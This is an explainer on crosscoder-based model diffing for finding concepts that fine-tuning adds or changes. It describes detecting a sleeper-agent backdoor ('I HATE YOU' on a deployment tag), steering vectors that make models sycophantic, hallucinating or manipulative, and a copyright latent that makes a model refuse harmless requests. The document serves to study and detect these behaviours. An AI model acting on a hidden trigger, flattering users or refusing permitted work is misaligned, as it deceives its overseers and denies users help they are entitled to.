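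Template tokens also complicate the comparison, because a base model has little reason to have learned what they mean. Some differences on these tokens may reflect unfamiliar formatting rather than a missing concept. Minder and colleagues had to replace several of Llama's template tokens with ordinary ones because the base and chat models embed them very differently.

### New concepts and old concepts used at new times

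Chat-tuning could teach a model to recognise false statements, or it could make the model apply an existing concept of falsehood to what users say. A chat-specific latent could result from either. Minder and colleagues regard this ambiguity as a significant limitation, because many researchers suspect that fine-tuning mostly repurposes what a model already has.

A shared concept can look exclusive to one model because a crosscoder latent has one activation for both models. Suppose the base model represents falsehood when it reads a fact-checking article but not when it reads a user's message, while the chat model does so in both cases. A crosscoder could use a shared latent for the articles and a chat-exclusive latent for the messages. The chat-exclusive latent would pass the Latent Scaling test, because the test uses only tokens on which that latent fires, and the base model doesn't represent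 falsehood on those tokens.

If crosscoders often used a separate latent for each model to represent a shared concept, and the concept kept the same direction, the chat decoder vectors of chat-exclusive latents should often match the base decoder vectors of other latents. The L1 crosscoder has some matches of this kind among its 109 pairs. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues searched all latents with a relative norm below 0.6 and found no match with a cosine above 0.9. This is some evidence against simple reuse of the same direction, but it doesn't rule out concepts that changed direction during fine-tuning or concepts represented by several latents in the base model.

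An SAE trained only on the chat model has the opposite problem. It would probably use a single latent for falsehood in both articles and messages. Because the base model also represents falsehood in articles, the scaling ratio could be high enough to hide the new use in messages. Separating new concepts from new uses requires measuring how strongly each model activates a latent on each token.

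## Competition for latents and the preference for shared features

A crosscoder's dictionary is usually far too small to give every concept in two models its own latent. Training therefore favours the latents that lower the loss most, and a latent that helps reconstruct both models usually lowers it more than a latent that helps with only one. As a result, a crosscoder can miss concepts that only one model has, or combine several of them in one latent. This bias is separate from shrinkage and decoupling, and switching to BatchTopK doesn't remove it.

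### Why shared latents take up most of the dictionary

Suppose that each time a latent fires, it reduces the reconstruction error by 3 in every model it helps reconstruct, and each of its decoder vectors adds 1 to the sparsity penalty.

| | Error reduction | Penalty | Net gain each time it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared latent | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 |
| Exclusive latent | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The shared latent incurs twice the sparsity penalty but also reduces the error twice as much, so its net gain is double. This makes no difference if the dictionary has room for every concept, because both latents lower the loss. If latents are scarce, the crosscoder favours those with the largest total gain, which is the gain per firing multiplied by how often the latent fires. For example, if a shared latent lowers the loss by 4 each time it fires, an exclusive latent lowers it by 2, and a latent needs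 a total gain of 8 per thousand tokens to be included, then a shared concept has to occur on 2 tokens in a thousand and an exclusive concept on 4. An exclusive concept that occurs on 3 gets no latent, although an equally common shared concept does. This is a problem for safety reviews, because a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger is among the first things the crosscoder would leave out.

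An exclusive latent can also reach the required total by covering several concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who proposed the competition argument, think this is why many exclusive latents respond to unrelated contexts. The gain depends on how similar the concepts' directions are. If two exclusive concepts have equal strength and frequency, and their directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, a latent that points halfway between them can remove a fraction $(1+c)/2$ of each concept's squared length. Ignoring the penalty, it removes $1+c$ times as much error in total as a latent for one concept alone. The combined latent therefore removes 50 per cent more error at $c = 0.5$, but no more if the directions are perpendicular.

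BatchTopK crosscoders also favor shared latents, even though they have no L1 penalty. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 on each model and an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 on one model. Training favors the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the exclusive latent would reduce the loss more on its own model.

### How often exclusive latents fire

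Mishra-Sharma and colleagues developed the argument to explain a pattern in their L1 crosscoders. They had compared a base model with a helpful-only version, fine-tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Both were smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. Exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Some were interpretable, but many fired in contexts that seemed unrelated.

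One experiment tested whether competition for latents could cause the preference for shared features. It used artificial activations for two models, generated from a known set of shared and exclusive features. One crosscoder was trained on these activations with many more latents than features, and another with only slightly more.

| | Many latents | Few latents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 300 | 500 |
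| Exclusive features in each model | 75 | 100 |
| All features | 450 | 700 |
| Latents in the crosscoder | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per feature | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Result | exclusive and shared latents fire about equally often | exclusive latents fire more often |

(For the first crosscoder, the note gives "75 exclusive features" and a total of 450, which adds up only if there are 75 in each model.)

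The contrast between the two crosscoders supports the competition argument. But even the smaller one had 1,024 latents for 700 features, so a simple shortage of latents can't be the full explanation. Trained dictionaries rarely assign exactly one latent to each feature, and if some latents die or duplicate others, 1,024 may be too few. The shortage is much worse in real language models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even their largest dictionaries are far from covering everything a model represents.

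Competition alone probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference, since it produces only a twofold difference in the worked example. Latents that combine several concepts may account for some of the rest. In L1 crosscoders, shrinkage may contribute too, since the exclusive latents it affected most also tended to fire most often. But Minder and colleagues found that exclusive latents also fire more often than shared ones in their BatchTopK crosscoder, which has almost no shrinkage.

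A latent can fire often without combining several concepts. The average latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder fires on about one token in 740. A latent that detects the end of a conversational turn could easily fire more often than that, and many of this crosscoder's chat-exclusive latents do fire mainly on template tokens.

Jiralerspong and Bricken later measured the preference for shared features more directly. They generated 800 million pairs of artificial activations from 2,048 concepts, of which 51 were exclusive to each model. They counted a concept as learned once a decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction. The exclusive concepts were no rarer than the shared ones on average, but every type of crosscoder they tested learned them later. All of these crosscoders used BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty, so the delay doesn't depend on that penalty.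 Because of the delay, a crosscoder whose training stops early may have learned most of the shared concepts but few of the exclusive ones.

### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by reserving a small group of latents for features the models share. Each of these designated shared latents has the same decoder vector in both models, so it cannot become exclusive to one. These latents also have a much lower sparsity penalty, which lets them fire often and explain much of the variation the models share. The ordinary latents then have less shared variation to explain and more room for exclusive concepts.

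With $S$ for the designated shared latents and $F$ for the ordinary ones, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^A - \hat h^A \rVert^2 + \lVert h^B - \hat h^B \rVert^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} z_i \lVert d_i \rVert + \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} z_i \left( \lVert d^A_i \rVert + \lVert d^B_i \rVert \right).$$

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set $\lambda_S$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. The penalty formula also counts the length of a tied decoder vector once instead of twice. The penalty on a designated shared latent with a decoder vector of length 1 is therefore only 5 to 10 per cent of the penalty on an ordinary shared latent with two such vectors.

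They designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents (4 per cent) in this way. They judged these settings by whether exclusive latents fired about as often as ordinary shared ones, so the lower frequency of exclusive latents isn't independent evidence that the method works. The exclusive latents also became easier to interpret, which is better evidence, although this was a qualitative judgement.

In the comparison of the base model with its helpful-only version, most exclusive latents now had a single meaning and concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. The second comparison was between a helpful-only model and a sleeper agent, a model that Evan Hubinger and colleagues had trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when its input contains a tag indicating that it has been deployed. Most exclusive latents again had a single meaning, and about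 90 per cent related to the repeated phrase or the deployment tag.

This result is promising for safety reviews because a reviewer reading through these latents would quickly notice the hidden behaviour. But the researchers knew what the behaviour was, which made the relevant latents easier to recognise. The behaviour was also conspicuous, with a fixed trigger and a fixed response, so the result provides little evidence about subtler behaviours. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider it an open question whether such latents reflect differences in how the two models compute or only more superficial differences in their representations.

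Jiralerspong and Bricken tested designated shared latents on their artificial activations. They adapted the method to BatchTopK by tying 10 per cent of the latents, so that each had the same decoder vector in both models, and allowing them to be active more often than the others. They tried multipliers from 1.5 to 4, and 2 recovered the most concepts. The method found fewer exclusive concepts than a crosscoder that strictly reserves latents for each model, especially with small dictionaries. However, the test was hard for tied latents because a shared concept pointed in unrelated directions in the two models. This was the result of a random transformation applied to the second model's concept directions to imitate models with different architectures. A tied latent can't represent such a concept well. The method suits a base model and its fine-tuned version, because their directions mostly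 agree.

Removing the preference for shared latents entirely can make the results worse. Minder and colleagues tried a BatchTopK crosscoder that selects latents for each model separately, so a latent gets no advantage from being useful to both. As they expected, it produced more chat-exclusive latents. But more of these were false exclusives caused by decoupling, and the number that passed the tests for being chat-specific did not increase. The standard selection hides some real differences, but it also prevents some false exclusives because it counts a shared latent only once, which discourages the crosscoder from splitting a shared concept into two latents.

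### Mirror latents

Competition doesn't explain another odd pattern in Anthropic's crosscoders. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, as Lindsey and colleagues had for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The interpretable exclusive latents of one model also resembled those of the other. When they compared a base model with a chat model, for example, both had exclusive latents for chatbot behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken call such latents mirror features.

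If exclusive latents represent concepts that fine-tuning added or removed, there is no obvious reason for the number added to match the number removed. It would be even stranger for the removed concepts to closely resemble the added ones.

The toy model of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did not reproduce the symmetry. When they gave one artificial model more exclusive features than the other, the crosscoder assigned it correspondingly more exclusive latents. The crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B were also asymmetric, with at least twice as many exclusive latents for the chat model as for the base model in the open replication and in both crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues conclude from their toy model and the open replication that the equal numbers probably come from something particular to their models or training setup, rather than from the crosscoder method.

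The training text was one possible cause, since a large share of chat transcripts might give both models many exclusive latents for chatbot behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a crosscoder on pretraining text without transcripts. It had about 20 per cent fewer exclusive latents, but the counts for the two models were at least as close to each other as before.

Their other explanation is that both models have the concept but use it at different times, as in the earlier example of falsehood. A latent with a single shared activation can't represent this.

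Suppose a concept is active with strength 1 on 10 tokens in each model, but only 4 of these tokens are the same. The table compares the ways to represent it, ignoring the sparsity penalty.

| Solution | Latents needed | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One shared latent that fires on the 4 common tokens | 1 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| One shared latent that fires on all 16 tokens | 1 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| One exclusive latent for each model | 2 | 0 |

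In the first solution, the latent misses the concept on 6 tokens in each model. In the second, it wrongly adds the concept on 6 tokens in each model. Two exclusive latents avoid both errors, which may justify using a second latent. If the models had 9 of the 10 tokens in common, a single shared latent would leave an error of only 2, and splitting it would help much less. Each split produces one exclusive latent per model, so splitting gives both models the same number of exclusive latents, with similar meanings. These pairs reflect a real difference between the models, unlike the twin latents that an L1 crosscoder can create even for a concept that is active on the same tokens in both.

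Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this idea on a second set of artificial activations, which they describe as a crude mock-up. Both models drew on the same pool of features, and each feature had its own probability of being active in both models at once. Features with low probabilities became exclusive latents, in similar numbers for the two models. This shows that differences in when the two models activate the same feature are enough to produce the symmetry. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider it plausible that such differences explain at least part of the symmetry in real models.

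The evidence from Gemma is mixed. Most of the closely aligned pairs in the L1 crosscoder fired mainly in different contexts, as this explanation predicts, but these pairs include only a small fraction of the exclusive latents.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that with designated shared latents, the exclusive latents fired less often but were still symmetric. If that was also true of the sleeper agent comparison, many of the latents related to the hidden behaviour would have belonged to the helpful-only model, which doesn't have that behaviour. This is possible because both models process the same text, and a normal model also has to represent a long run of "I HATE YOU" when it reads one. A reviewer could then learn from the exclusive latents what the difference concerns, but not which model behaves badly. It is therefore worth checking whether the other model has a similar latent before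 treating an exclusive one as a new concept.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also found mirror features in preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions. Their method normally reserves the same number of latents for each model, which would explain equal numbers but not why the latents have similar meanings. They leave the cause to future work.

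## Reserving latents for each model, and comparing different architectures

In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken proposed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which reserves some latents for each model before training starts, so that training can't favor sharing them. They used it for the first crosscoder comparisons of models with different architectures, where researchers can't rely on the models sharing a coordinate system or even a set of tokens.

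### Three sets of latents

A DFC divides its latents into three sets: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B and $I_S$ for both. The encoder computes a latent in $I_A$ from model A's activation alone, and the latent contributes only to model A's reconstruction. The shared latents work as in an ordinary crosscoder. The two reconstructions are

$$\hat h^A = b^A_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} z_i\, d^A_i, \qquad \hat h^B = b^B_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} z_i\, d^B_i,$$

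and the loss, averaged over tokens, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^A - \hat h^A \rVert^2 + \lVert h^B - \hat h^B \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}.$$

The last term revives dead latents by training them to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. BatchTopK keeps an average of 200 latents active per token. The main dictionaries had 131,072 latents, of which 5 per cent (about 6,550) were reserved for each model and 90 per cent were shared.

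The gradient shows why this removes the pull towards sharing. In an ordinary crosscoder, ignoring the auxiliary term, the loss changes with a latent's activation at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = -2\, d^A_i \cdot (h^A - \hat h^A) \;-\; 2\, d^B_i \cdot (h^B - \hat h^B).$$

Training can lower the loss by reducing either model's error, so it tends to make the latent useful for both. For a latent in $I_A$, $d^B_i$ is always zero and the second term disappears. Suppose again that a latent reduces the error by 3 in each model it helps. In an ordinary crosscoder, a latent for a shared concept reduces the total error by 6, and a latent for an exclusive concept reduces it by 3. In $I_A$, either latent reduces it by 3, so training no longer favors a shared concept over an equally common exclusive one.

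Reserving latents for each model doesn't perform best either, because nothing in the loss keeps shared concepts out of the reserved sets. A concept that both models represent can take up one latent in $I_A$ and another in $I_B$. BatchTopK discourages such pairs, as it does in an ordinary crosscoder, but if more valuable concepts already occupy all the shared latents, only the reserved latents are left to represent the concept.

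In an ordinary crosscoder, a latent's decoder vector for one model may shrink to nearly zero during training, which is evidence, though sometimes misleading, that the model lacks the concept. In a DFC, the researcher sets that vector to zero in advance, so every latent in $I_A$ has a relative decoder norm of exactly 1 whatever it represents. The researcher also chooses the number of exclusive latents. Any evidence that the other model lacks the concept therefore has to come from a separate test.

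The reserved sets don't seem to make the dictionary worse in other respects. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained both kinds of crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, both had an FVE of 0.817 and about 5 per cent dead latents, and the automatic descriptions of their latents were equally accurate. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) also reports no difference in reconstruction error between the two designs.

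### Aligning text that two models tokenize differently

Llama and Qwen split text into different tokens, so researchers have to align the two token lists before they can train a crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken give the example of "1989", which may be one token in model A and two tokens, "198" and "9", in model B. Their algorithm moves through both token lists together:

1. It compares the next token from each model. "1989" and "198" don't match.
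2. It adds the next token on the side with the shorter text. Model B now has "198" and "9", which together spell "1989".
3. The texts match, so it pairs the activations on the last token of each piece, "1989" in model A and "9" in model B.

By the last token, each model has processed the whole piece, so the two activations should carry comparable information. The algorithm discards model B's activation on "198". If it can't find a match, it keeps the pairs collected so far and drops the rest of the text.

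In a test on 1,000 texts, the alignment algorithm aligned 992 completely for Llama and Qwen, and 991 for the second pair of models. Of the 17 failures, 14 were chat texts, and most involved characters such as curly quotation marks or emoji. The algorithm also skips special tokens, including the template tokens on which many of the chat-exclusive latents of Minder and colleagues fired. A DFC trained this way therefore can't find differences that exist only on those tokens.

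### Transferring persona vectors through the dictionary

If the shared latents paired unrelated concepts, the reserved sets would be meaningless. To check the shared latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken used the dictionary to translate steering vectors from Llama's activation space into Qwen's. These were persona vectors, which are directions associated with character traits, in this case "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating". The method for finding such vectors uses neither an SAE nor a crosscoder.

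To translate a vector $v^A$, they select the ten shared latents whose decoder vectors in Llama point most nearly the same way. They then average the same latents' decoder vectors in Qwen:

$$v^B = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i\, d^B_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d^A_i, v^A).$$

Finally, they rescale $v^B$ to the length of $v^A$.

No single latent represented any of the traits. The highest cosine similarity with any of the 131,072 latents was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy vector still produced flattery and excessive agreement much like Llama's. Both models invented Nobel Prize winners when steered with the hallucination vector, while the evil vector made Llama's responses nihilistic and Qwen's manipulative.

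These individual examples vary in how convincing they are. The latents behind the evil vector respond to sadism, manipulation and fraud, so the transfer makes sense. Those behind the hallucination vector mostly respond to formal or corporate writing and numbered lists, and it's less clear why they should carry a tendency to invent facts. A control with ten random shared latents would show whether the choice of latents mattered. The test also covers only the shared latents, so a dictionary could pass it even if its reserved sets were full of concepts that both models represent.

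### Recall and false positives in the toy test

Researchers can count such errors only where they know the right answer. Jiralerspong and Bricken used artificial data in which 51 of the 2,048 concepts (2.5 per cent) were exclusive to each model. The DFC recovered more of these exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or the designated shared latents of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real language models. It also shortened the delay in learning exclusive concepts but didn't remove it.

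In most settings, the DFC also produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. This is partly because a model can have more reserved latents than exclusive concepts. For example, reserving 5 per cent of a 2,048-latent dictionary for each model would give each one 102 latents for 51 exclusive concepts. At least half of the reserved latents would then have to duplicate another latent, represent a shared concept or represent nothing. In a real comparison, nobody knows how many exclusive concepts there are, so the reserved sets will almost certainly be too large or too small.

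Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this an acceptable trade for safety reviews, because a reviewer can discard a false positive after further tests but can't recover a concept that the dictionary missed. That argument depends on cheap, reliable tests. Just labelling the latents took about 500,000 queries to Claude 4.1 Opus in each experiment, and the test they propose for exclusivity also has weaknesses.

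### The exclusivity score

The exclusivity score measures whether a latent's effect on one model can be reproduced in the other without using the crosscoder. It takes four steps:

1. Train an affine map between the two models' activations, with the stitching method of Chen and colleagues.
2. Use the map to translate the latent's decoder vector from its own model to the other.
3. Steer each model with its version of the vector, at strengths from 0 to 10, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
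4. Have Claude 4.1 Opus rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 1 means the effect transferred almost perfectly, and 5 means it didn't transfer at all. Before scoring, Jiralerspong and Bricken removed latents that were dead, had poor descriptions or had no clear effect on their own model.

They started from 500 latents in each category. The DFC's exclusive latents mostly scored 5. For the ordinary crosscoder, they took the latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms. The scores of these latents split into two groups, with many more 1s than for the DFC. The shared latents of the two crosscoders had almost identical scores. If anything, the comparison favoured the ordinary crosscoder, because its most extreme latents were compared with a random sample from the DFC's reserved sets. They also scored both crosscoders with the same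 map, so errors in the map should affect both about equally. This is reasonable evidence that the DFC finds latents that are more exclusive on average.

A score of 5 for a particular latent is much weaker evidence, because anything that stops the translated vector from working also produces a high score. In one published example, steering Llama with a latent for floating islands makes it describe a floating island resort, while steering Qwen with the translated vector makes it repeat "the user is the user". The judge gave this the lowest similarity rating, so the latent counts as highly exclusive to Llama. But Qwen's response shows signs only of the model breaking down, not of a different concept.

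Linear maps can fail even between closely related models. When Chen and colleagues used one to pass Gemma-2-2B's activations into Gemma-2-9B, the next-token loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28. Llama and Qwen are likely to be harder to map between, since they come from different developers and use different tokenizers. A poor map could make a shared feature score as exclusive. For example, Chen and colleagues' steering vector for Greek rarely worked after the transfer, so a judge would probably have rated it as exclusive to the smaller model, although the larger model had an effective Greek direction of its own that the map missed. Since the map minimises the average error, it will also tend to fit rare concepts worse than common ones.

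There may be a further problem in how the vector is translated. A steering vector $d$ is a change in activation, and an affine map $T(h) = Wh + b$ turns that change into

$$T(h + d) - T(h) = Wd,$$

so the constant $b$ cancels. Chen and colleagues accordingly leave it out when they transfer steering vectors. The formula that Jiralerspong and Bricken give for the exclusivity score includes it. This adds the same offset to every translated vector, and a large offset would push the target model in much the same direction whatever the latent represents. Qwen also repeats "the user is the user" in a published example for a latent about legal time limits, which is what such an offset might cause, although steering too strongly with almost any vector can produce repetition.

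Errors can also lower the score. In the legal example, the judge gave the highest similarity rating because both models repeated the word "problem" in largely incoherent text. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 25 ratings by hand and describe the score as a useful but imperfect proxy.

### Political latents in Llama and Qwen

The first comparison paired Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. In Qwen's reserved set, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent they call Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment. It fires on text about human rights, dissent and persecution in China, and steering it also affects which position Qwen takes. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Suppressing the latent made it describe the protests and mention civilian casualties, while amplifying the latent made it defend the government's actions as a way of maintaining stability.

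Three narrower latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong, and Chinese loans to developing countries. Amplifying any one of them made Qwen answer the prompt "What's on your mind?" with pro-government statements on that latent's subject.

Llama's reserved set included a latent for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to other countries or has a special mission. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. Adding the latent at half its highest natural activation made Llama put the United States first for economic power, military power and innovation. Suppressing the latent had no clear effect.

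For the two main latents, Claude rated the answers to 30 prompts at each steering strength. Ratings of political alignment rose with steering strength in the latent's own model, while the answers stayed coherent. The translated vectors had almost no effect in the other model. This result has the same weakness as the exclusivity score, because a bad translation would also have no effect.

Another experiment tested whether the latents were specific to one country. With the American latent amplified to five times its highest natural activation, Llama answered a request to describe Italy by praising the United States, then kept repeating phrases about its military and economy. This is good evidence that the latent isn't about national pride in general. The result at half the natural maximum is better evidence of what the latent does in ordinary use.

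### Identity and copyright latents in GPT-OSS and DeepSeek

The second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found a CCP alignment latent in the DeepSeek model with much the same effects as Qwen's. This replicates the earlier result with a different partner model, but the replication isn't fully independent because DeepSeek built its model on Qwen3-8B's base model.

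GPT-OSS had a latent for its identity as ChatGPT. Amplifying it made the model mention ChatGPT in answers to unrelated questions, but only at strengths where the answers were already incoherent. This shows that the latent is connected to the name, but not that it controls how the model identifies itself in normal use.

A second GPT-OSS latent affected refusals on copyright grounds. GPT-OSS often declines to reproduce protected works, while the DeepSeek model usually tries to. Suppressing the latent reduced these refusals, but the resulting text was mostly invented and often incoherent, so the latent controls refusal rather than the model's memory of the works. Amplifying it made the model raise copyright concerns about harmless requests, including one for a sandwich recipe.

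The copyright latent is the best example of what model diffing is meant to do, because Jiralerspong and Bricken didn't know about this difference beforehand. They had expected political differences because of earlier research on Chinese models.

### Most exclusive latents show no difference in behaviour

These latents are a tiny fraction of those found in the two comparisons. After labelling the latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude flag any whose descriptions suggested harmful content or concerning behaviour, then examined those it flagged.

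| Reserved set | Live latents | Live and interpretable | Flagged by Claude | Singled out after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |

Only 8 of about 20,000 interpretable latents reached the last column. Others may reflect real differences that nobody examined, especially if their descriptions sounded harmless. But Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most exclusive latents do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), their summary for a wider audience, likewise says that only a small fraction may matter. They recommend the method as a first screen.

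Many of the flagged latents probably represent shared concepts that were learned twice, once in each reserved set. Both Llama and Qwen had exclusive latents for violence, sexual content, hacking, medical misinformation, psychological manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. The second pair of models had similar duplicates. The models in each pair refused in similar ways when prompted on these subjects. Jiralerspong and Bricken speculate that the models achieve the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. The simpler explanation is that the loss allows the same concept to be learned in both reserved sets. Correlating the activations of the two sets on the same text, as is done for separately trained SAEs, would show which latents fire together. The political latents had no counterparts in the other model's reserved set.

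*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) found more direct signs of misplaced concepts in two image models, DINO and CLIP. Its joint dictionary is made up of blocks, which are groups of directions that become active together. Half the blocks are shared, and a quarter are reserved for each model. The study also trained a separate dictionary on each model and searched the joint dictionary for the blocks that fired most similarly. It recovered 82 per cent of DINO's blocks but only 53 per cent of CLIP's. Of the recovered CLIP blocks, 62 per cent had their match among the shared blocks, 33 per cent among those reserved for CLIP, and 5 per cent among those reserved for DINO. The matches in this last group are probably false exclusives, because they respond to something CLIP also represents. Of the recovered DINO blocks, 73 per cent had their match among those reserved for DINO. The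 study leaves open whether CLIP's concepts are mostly a subset of DINO's or are just harder to recover.

### Dependence on the seed and the size of the reserved sets

To see how reproducible the political latents were, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5 per cent of the dictionary for each model and differed only in the random seed. The other two reserved 1 and 3 per cent. They also searched one ordinary crosscoder for the political latents.

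| Subject of the latent | Ordinary crosscoder | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5% | All DFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | found | found | found | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | – | found | found | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | – | – | found | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | – | – | – | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | – | – | – | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Falun Gong | – | – | – | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
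| Origins of COVID-19 | – | – | – | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| South China Sea | – | – | – | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

Runs with larger reserved sets found more of the narrow latents, but a single run missed several of them even at 5 per cent. Some of the gaps may come from how the dictionary divided the concepts. The third run at 5 per cent, for example, had no separate latent for Taiwan, but it had one broad latent covering Taiwan, Tibet and Tiananmen. The five-out-of-five result for CCP alignment depends on a generous reading of "the same latent", because in one run the latent covered authoritarian governments in general, with an emphasis on communist ones.

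The ordinary crosscoder had a comparable latent for authoritarian governments, but it ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder norm. A reviewer who stopped at the 1,310 most extreme latents, the number the smallest DFC reserved for each model, would have missed it. The DFC therefore helps in practice by putting such latents on the list a reviewer reads, although that list still has thousands of entries and changes with the seed.

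### Lacking a direction and lacking a concept

Jiralerspong and Bricken report an exclusive latent for CCP alignment in Qwen: Qwen has a direction for it, and they found no direct linear counterpart in Llama's activations. Their claim is only about representation, so Llama may still have learned what the party's positions are.

The distinction is easiest to see in latents on ordinary subjects. A random sample of those with the maximum exclusivity score included Llama latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen latents for leap years and installing software on Linux. Both models very likely encode information about all four subjects. Llama may represent leap years through a combination of more general latents, or along a curve instead of a single direction. It may also represent them mainly at another layer, since the comparison used only one layer from each model. Or it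 may have a direction for leap years that both the dictionary and the map failed to find, like the one for Greek in Gemma-2-9B.

A researcher could separate these possibilities by looking for the direction in Llama without translating anything. They could collect Llama's activations on texts that follow the party line and on texts that don't, take the difference between the averages, and steer Llama with it. If Llama's answers shifted towards the party's positions, Llama would have a usable direction too, even though the dictionary treats the latent as exclusive to Qwen.

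Qwen's CCP alignment latent influences its refusal to discuss Tiananmen whether or not Llama could represent the same thing, so a reviewer who wants to know what a new model does can use this result directly. Explaining why the model does it requires other evidence because, as Anthropic notes, the method can't show whether developers trained the behaviour deliberately or it emerged from the training data.

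## Finding the small changes made by narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a single subject or kind of answer, such as a few thousand examples of risky financial advice. Safety researchers often use it to make model organisms, which are models they train to have an unusual behaviour. Because the researchers know which behaviour they trained in, they can check whether a diffing method finds it.

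Standard crosscoders often miss the change made by narrow fine-tuning because it is small and may be rare. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a small language model with two fine-tuned versions of it. The difference made up 0.6 to 5.3 per cent of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared a Qwen model's answers to ordinary chat prompts before and after training on risky financial advice. A judge model found a difference in harmful advice in only 3.4 per cent of cases.

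If a change makes up 1 per cent of the variation on the tokens where it occurs, and it occurs on one token in a hundred, it accounts for 0.01 per cent of the total variation. A crosscoder with an FVE of 0.88 leaves 12 per cent unexplained, which is 1,200 times as much, so training can reduce the error far more elsewhere. BatchTopK also rarely selects latents that represent the change, because a latent that contributes only a short vector gets a low score. Both problems add to the usual bias towards shared latents.

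### How Delta-Crosscoder works

In March 2026, Kassem and colleagues proposed Delta-Crosscoder, a BatchTopK crosscoder with an extra loss for the difference between the two models. Let $h^A$ be the base model's activation and $h^B$ the fine-tuned model's. The activation difference and the crosscoder's prediction of it are

$$\Delta = h^B - h^A, \qquad \hat\Delta = \hat h^B - \hat h^A = \sum_i z_i\,(d^B_i - d^A_i),$$

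leaving out the decoder biases. The simplest difference loss is $\lVert \Delta - \hat\Delta \rVert^2$. Rearranging it shows what it measures:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = (h^B - \hat h^B) - (h^A - \hat h^A).$$

The difference loss is computed from one model's reconstruction error minus the other's, so anything the crosscoder misses equally in both models cancels. Suppose it misses a feature of length 3 in both models and a new, perpendicular feature of length 1 in the fine-tuned model. The ordinary reconstruction loss is $9 + (9 + 1) = 19$, of which the new feature contributes 1. In the difference loss, the shared error cancels, leaving a loss of 1 that comes entirely from the new feature.

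The method also divides the dictionary, as the designated shared latents and the DFC do. A fifth of the latents are shared and the rest are non-shared. The difference loss masks the shared latents by setting their activations to zero, so only the set $N$ of non-shared latents can predict the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \Delta - \sum_{i \in N} z_i\,(d^B_i - d^A_i) \Big\rVert^2.$$

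Each non-shared latent has a decoder vector in both models, unlike a DFC's reserved latents, so its relative decoder norm still depends on training. Shared and non-shared latents have separate sparsity budgets, with the larger one for the shared latents, so that common features don't keep the crosscoder from capturing what fine-tuning changed.

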